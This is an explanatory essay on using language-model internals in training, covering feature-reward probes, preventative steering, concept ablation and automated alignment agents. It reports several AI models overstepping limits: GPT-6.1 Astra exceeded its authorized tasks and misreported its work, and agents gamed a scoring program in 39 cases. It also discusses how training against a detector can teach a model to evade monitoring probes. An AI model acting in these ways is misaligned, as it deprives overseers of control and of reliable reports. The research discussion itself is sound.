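Christopher Potts, another member of the AxBench team, answers sceptics in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025). He points out that neural networks are closed systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up on understanding. He also lists cases where analysis led to better models. In 2013, for example, Zeiler and Fergus used a new way of examining an image network to design one that beat the best results of the time. In response to the bitter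 lesson, Potts argues that such insights can make a general method scale better. For instance, researchers who studied how transformers represent word order found a better scheme, which helped make today's very long inputs possible.

In most of these successes, researchers used what they had learned to design a better network and then trained it. The successes support the view that understanding helps people choose a good structure, as with the inputs of Stockfish's network, but they are weaker evidence that it helps people repair a network they already have. Potts also counts informal analysis of how networks learn and behave as interpretability research. That definition is so broad that it would include almost any careful debugging of an opaque model.

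Potts concedes most on safety. In 2025 OpenAI's model GPT-4o became extremely flattering towards its users. People noticed the problem in its answers, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody identified a responsible circuit or weight. Potts writes that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on massive behavioural testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for when such tests begin to fail.

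Better tools could still change the conclusions drawn from studies of editing and steering. Most of these studies used models with fewer than ten billion parameters, and the number of edits achieved rose from a few hundred to 10,000 in about two years. Potts wants researchers to favour methods with a clear path from analysis to improvement, and one candidate is to use a network's internal activity to guide its training.

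## Using a language model's internals to guide its training

Developers normally improve a language model without looking inside it. They test its behaviour, find a fault, change the training data or the rewards, train the model further and test it again. OpenAI dealt with GPT-4o's flattery this way. Some researchers now want to read a model's internal activity during training and use what they find to influence what it learns.

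### Testing and retraining: GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was more reliable than its predecessor at taking only the actions a user had permitted. OpenAI attributed its progress on such behaviour to changes throughout training, from the choice of text at the start to the grading in *reinforcement learning*. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

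The next version lost some of this progress. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it in late September. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back and sometimes misreported what it had done.

Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* summarizes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and having it keep working when it meets obstacles. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less "lazy" but worse at staying in scope. The two behaviours are apparently hard to separate, as premise 3 would require, and a failed test doesn't show which data, reward or weights caused the failure.

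OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had briefly paused training its most capable systems and resumed after cutting off their internet access. OpenAI said that the new model followed users' directions more closely when making slides, documents and spreadsheets. This is different from staying within authorized limits, and Bloomberg doesn't report how OpenAI dealt with the problem of models exceeding those limits.

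### Two proposals for looking inside

Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, thinks many risks of AI would be much easier to address if models were interpretable. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (Amodei, 2025) gives the example of jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's safeguards. Developers now find jailbreaks by trying them out, but with an interpretable model they might be able to block whole classes of them. Amodei hopes for a tool that, like a medical scan, would detect a wide range of problems. Developers would then correct these with ordinary training and scan the model again.

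Amodei's evidence is modest. In one experiment at Anthropic, a team deliberately gave a model a fault and asked other teams to find it. Several did, some with the help of interpretability tools. Amodei concedes that there is still a gap between such tools and practical benefits.

*Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), by Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, proposes using interpretability in training itself. Goodfire's chief scientist, Thomas McGrath, compares this to moving from selective breeding to genetic engineering, where the engineer chooses the changes directly instead of selecting among the results. Goodfire calls present practice "guess-and-check" because developers learn what a model has picked up from its data only by testing it afterwards.

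The essay's example is a text in which a model does simple arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts improves the model's arithmetic but also makes it talk like a pirate. To separate the two effects, Goodfire starts from the gradient, which describes how a change in the model's internal state would affect the training error. It compares the gradient with the directions that a sparse autoencoder has found:

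contribution = activation × (direction · gradient)

It then averages this over the text. Suppose that at one token the gradient is (2, 1). The "arithmetic" feature has direction (1, 0) and an activation of 3, and the "pirate" feature has direction (0, 1) and an activation of 4 (invented values). Their contributions are

3 × 2 = 6 and 4 × 1 = 4

A developer who sees these contributions could decide to keep the first effect and discard the second. But deleting the pirate direction from the gradient eventually fails, because training on the same data still rewards pirate talk and the network learns another way to represent it. Goodfire therefore looks for methods that don't "fight" the training process. It acknowledges its current methods mostly shape fairly simple behaviours and small circuits.

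Goodfire has a commercial interest in this argument. *Features as Rewards*, the company's post about the experiment described below, ends with an advertisement for Silico, its platform for designing models in this way.

### Preventing unwanted lessons

Two methods from 2025 tried to control what a model learns from given data. In *Persona Vectors*, researchers working with Anthropic looked for directions that represent character traits, such as malice, flattery and a tendency to make things up. To find each direction, they prompted a model to show a trait and then to avoid it, and took the difference between the average activations, as in ordinary steering. When they trained models on flawed data, shifts along these directions correlated strongly with changes in the traits.

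The researchers then added the unwanted direction to the internal state during training, a method they called preventative steering. Suppose the model would fit the training data best with its state 3 units further along the flattery direction (an invented value). If the developers add those 3 units themselves, the weights don't need to change much to produce them. When the developers stop adding the direction after training, most of the flattery disappears too. In tests on models with seven and eight billion parameters, preventative steering limited the growth of the unwanted traits and preserved general ability better than steering the finished model did.

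*Concept ablation fine-tuning*, from Casademunt, Juang and colleagues, does the reverse and removes a direction during training:

h′ = h − (h · w)w

Here h is the internal state and w is a direction of length 1. If h is (3, 4) and w is (0, 1), the new state is (3, 0), so the rest of the network can't use whatever the second number represented. Training then has to adjust the weights to fit the data without that information. After training, the model runs without this change to its internal state.

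The researchers tested it on a surprising side effect of fine-tuning. A model that learns to write computer code with security holes may also start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. They looked for directions that training on such code had affected, interpreted them using example texts, and removed those that seemed related to the malicious behaviour. The model then gave about a tenth as many malicious answers and still learned the coding task.

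Here people decided what to change by interpreting the network's parts, and the change carried over to questions outside the training data. This supports premise 2 better than most of the editing results do. But the researchers had to find the right directions first, and they tested the method on fine-tuning runs, which are far shorter than the full training of a large model.

### Rewarding corrections with probes

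Goodfire's first demonstration of intentional design targets hallucinations, false claims that a model presents as facts. An external checker can find them by searching the web, but checking every claim in millions of answers is expensive. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) replaced most of this checking with probes that read the model's internal activity.

They worked with Gemma-3-12B-IT, a model from Google with 12 billion parameters, and about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. The method has five steps:

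1. Gemma answers questions. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, marks the factual claims in the answers and checks them by searching the web.
2. The researchers train one probe to find claims in a text and another to estimate the probability that a claim is false.
3. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma considers it separately and decides whether to keep it, retract it or correct it.
4. Two more probes, also trained on Gemini's judgements, estimate whether a retraction or a correction has solved the problem.
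5. Reinforcement learning makes successful retractions and corrections more likely.

The reward in the last step is a product:

reward = clarity × relevance × probe score

The original Gemma model judges clarity and relevance from the text. With invented values, a clear and relevant correction might score 0.9 × 1.0 × 0.7 = 0.63, while a garbled one with a probe score of 0.9 but a clarity score of 0.3 would score 0.27. The original Gemma also supplies the internal activity that the reward probes read, and it stays frozen (unchanged) while the researchers train a copy.

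In AxBench, probes were good at detecting concepts but poor at steering. Feature rewards only need probes to detect concepts, because reinforcement learning finds the changes to the weights. This is constrained fitting in which the training objective includes a reading of the model's internals. The researchers had to know what a few probes measured, but not what any weight does. Prasad and colleagues say that the mechanisms behind the changes "remain, as in much of deep learning, elusive".

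### How much of the improvement came from training

The full method, which includes monitoring the model as it writes, reduced the number of hallucinations by 58%. For each flagged claim, the trained model proposed 32 responses, the probes helped choose the best one, and the program inserted it into the answer before the model continued.

| Version | Reduction in hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Trained model, monitoring, corrections inserted while it writes | 58% |
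| Trained model, monitoring, corrections kept separate | 31% |
| Untrained model, monitoring, corrections inserted while it writes | about the same as the row above |
| Trained model alone | 10% |

Training on feature rewards made the model itself only 10% less likely to hallucinate. Of the remaining reduction, 35 percentage points came from the effect of inserted corrections on the text that followed. A model that has just retracted a false date doesn't build on it, and it may also become more careful. The other 13 points came from the corrections and retractions themselves. The untrained model achieved about half the total reduction with the same monitoring.

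The probes also missed many errors. When corrections were inserted, 85% of the claims the probes flagged were false, but they caught only 56 of every 100 false claims. Of those 56, the trained model corrected about 12, retracted about 20, and handled the other 24 badly.

The probes did give the researchers information that they couldn't get by asking the model. In a separate test, the untrained Gemma wrote 256 responses to each false claim. When the researchers used the probes to choose among them, the success rate was nearly 15 percentage points higher than when they used Gemma's own ratings from 1 to 10.

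### Cost and side effects

Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,818 computing the rewards for the first 300 of 360 training steps. They estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064, about 90 times as much. These figures cover only the cost of the rewards. The method reduces the need for an expensive checker but doesn't remove it, because the researchers still needed Gemini's judgements to train the probes.

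A model could hallucinate less by making fewer claims, so Prasad and colleagues checked for this and other side effects. Without inserted corrections, the trained model made 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini chose the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time. Scores on ten standard tests were also similar, with the largest drop, from 69.2% to 67.2%, on a test of general knowledge.

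With inserted corrections, the number of claims fell to 59.1 per answer. In rare cases, repeated or severe corrections also made the text break down. Gemini both supplied the labels for the probes and judged the final answers. The researchers checked many of its judgements by hand, but a blind spot in Gemini could still affect both the training and the test.

### Spoiling the detector

The main objection to this approach is that training a model against a detector can ruin the detector. If developers reward a model whenever a detector finds nothing wrong, the model's score can rise either because its behaviour improves or because the detector stops recognizing the bad behaviour. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this argument in 2022. In 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique", because developers would lose their view of a model's reasoning when they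 most needed it.

Amodei makes a similar point about his proposed scan. He thinks interpretability should work like exam questions that the model never sees during training, so developers should be very hesitant to train production models directly on the scan's results. Repeatedly using a scan to decide what to change in training also weakens it as an independent check, though much more slowly.

Goodfire's first safeguard is to run the probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the trained model's text. The trained model therefore can't improve its reward just by changing how it represents a falsehood internally. The second safeguard is to require clear and relevant text. The trained model could still learn to write false corrections that the frozen copy misjudges, so the researchers had to check whether this had happened.

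Prasad and colleagues found little sign that the model had learned to evade the probes. Gemini's grading indicated that hallucinations had really fallen, and the reward probes chose corrections equally well whether applied to the original model or the trained one. The researchers conclude that in this case the desired behaviour was easier for the model to learn than evasion, but they accept that this could change with more training. They could also check the facts by searching the web, whereas deception is harder to check from outside, which is why Amodei wants an internal check for it.

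Goodfire suggests using different tools for the final check than for training. Training needs tools that take little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, while a one-off inspection before release could use slower and more thorough ones. Goodfire presents this as a hypothesis that needs testing, and notes that the two sets of tools may fail together if both rely on the same assumption about how networks represent concepts.

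In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), Steven Byrnes, a researcher on brain-like AI, accepts the objection to using interpretability in training when the system is a language model, and calls the straightforward version "almost definitely a very bad idea". He offers a qualified defence of the approach for systems that keep their beliefs separate from their desires, as he thinks the human brain does.

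His example is compassion. People feel bad when they believe that a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away, so something in the brain must turn a belief into a reward. This reward changes what people want, but it doesn't directly rewrite the belief. People don't start believing that their friend is fine just because they would feel better if it were true. In a system that works this way, a detector that reads beliefs could therefore remain accurate while its output is used to train desires.

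Byrnes later added a correction saying that if the system already has a way of misbehaving that the detector misses, and happens to use it, the reward will make that misbehavior more common. He still considers the approach worth studying, but he isn't confident that it would work. Language models have no such division between beliefs and desires. A reader commenting on his post suggested restricting the rewards' effect to the weights responsible for desires, but noted that such weights may not exist.

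*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* suggests that some opponents may worry less about the research itself than about large AI companies adopting its methods and damaging their own safety checks. It replies that these companies have highly optimized training systems, which would be very hard to change. That difficulty makes careless adoption less likely, but it would also slow the adoption of a method that worked.

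### Automated trial and error

Guess-and-check has meanwhile become much easier. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour, including deception, flattery, hallucination and giving in to jailbreaks. Two of the three researchers work at Anthropic, and the agents ran on its model Claude Opus 4.8.

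For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research and the results so far, proposed a training method and wrote the code. A second copy of Claude checked that the code followed the rules, which banned using test data or answers from stronger models. The agent then trained a small open model, with two to seven billion parameters, for about half an hour on one graphics processor.

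A separate program measured how far each method had closed the gap to a perfect score:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

Raising a score from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, closes half the gap to 1. The program combined the shares of the gap closed on three to five tests by taking their geometric mean, which is zero if any share is zero. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by improving on only some of the tests. The program rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's ability in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

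For all ten behaviours, the top method also improved results on a test that the agents never saw. The methods selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and in simulated conversations they reduced the unwanted behaviour in almost every comparison. Chen and colleagues asked 28 researchers for ideas on seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea each time, after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and each of the agents' best scores was the highest of about 150 noisy ones.

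Chen and colleagues examined 1,601 methods proposed by agents, and most of the approaches they highlight didn't involve the model's internals. Against flattery, 98% of the methods had the model write answers that didn't flatter and then trained it on them. Against power seeking, 95% trained the model to prefer one of two answers. Against jailbreaks, however, the agents drew on earlier research that had linked an internal direction to refusing requests, and their methods combined edits to that direction with ordinary safety training.

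In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 and was allowed only to create training data, so it couldn't use the model's internals. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best dataset, which had only about 2,400 examples, produced a model that scored 65% in simulated conversations covering all ten behaviours. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. However, the agent had used the same kind of simulated conversation to choose its data, and the early version had already received some training on desired behaviour.

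### What trial and error can't measure

These results weaken the practical case for understanding models when developers already have good tests for a fault. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so developers could afford hundreds of attempts without knowing why the successful ones worked. Stockfish's volunteers improve their engine in the same way. These results support the rival claim that computing power can replace insight.

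But the tests have to be good. When the agents worked with only one test, their improvements didn't carry over to others. Chen and colleagues also caught agents cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases, most often by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. None of these became a reported result. The researchers warn that agents trying harder to avoid detection could do more damage, and that rare or new faults may have no test.

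Other faults may appear only when a model works on its own for days, so each attempt to fix them is slow. OpenAI's tests revealed the scope problem in GPT-6.1 Astra, so developers could work on it by trial and error. But a half-hour experiment on a small model may not show how a much more capable model behaves in the middle of a long task.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises the more general problem that automated AI safety research could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. Developers would then be confident in an unsafe model. Better understanding of the model's internals could help by giving them evidence that doesn't depend on its visible behaviour.

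Probes could also supply some of the missing tests, as they did for hallucinations. An automated researcher could then try hundreds of ways to improve a model's score on a probe. But this search would select for anything that raised the score, including ways of misleading the probe, so developers would need a separate check that the search had never used.
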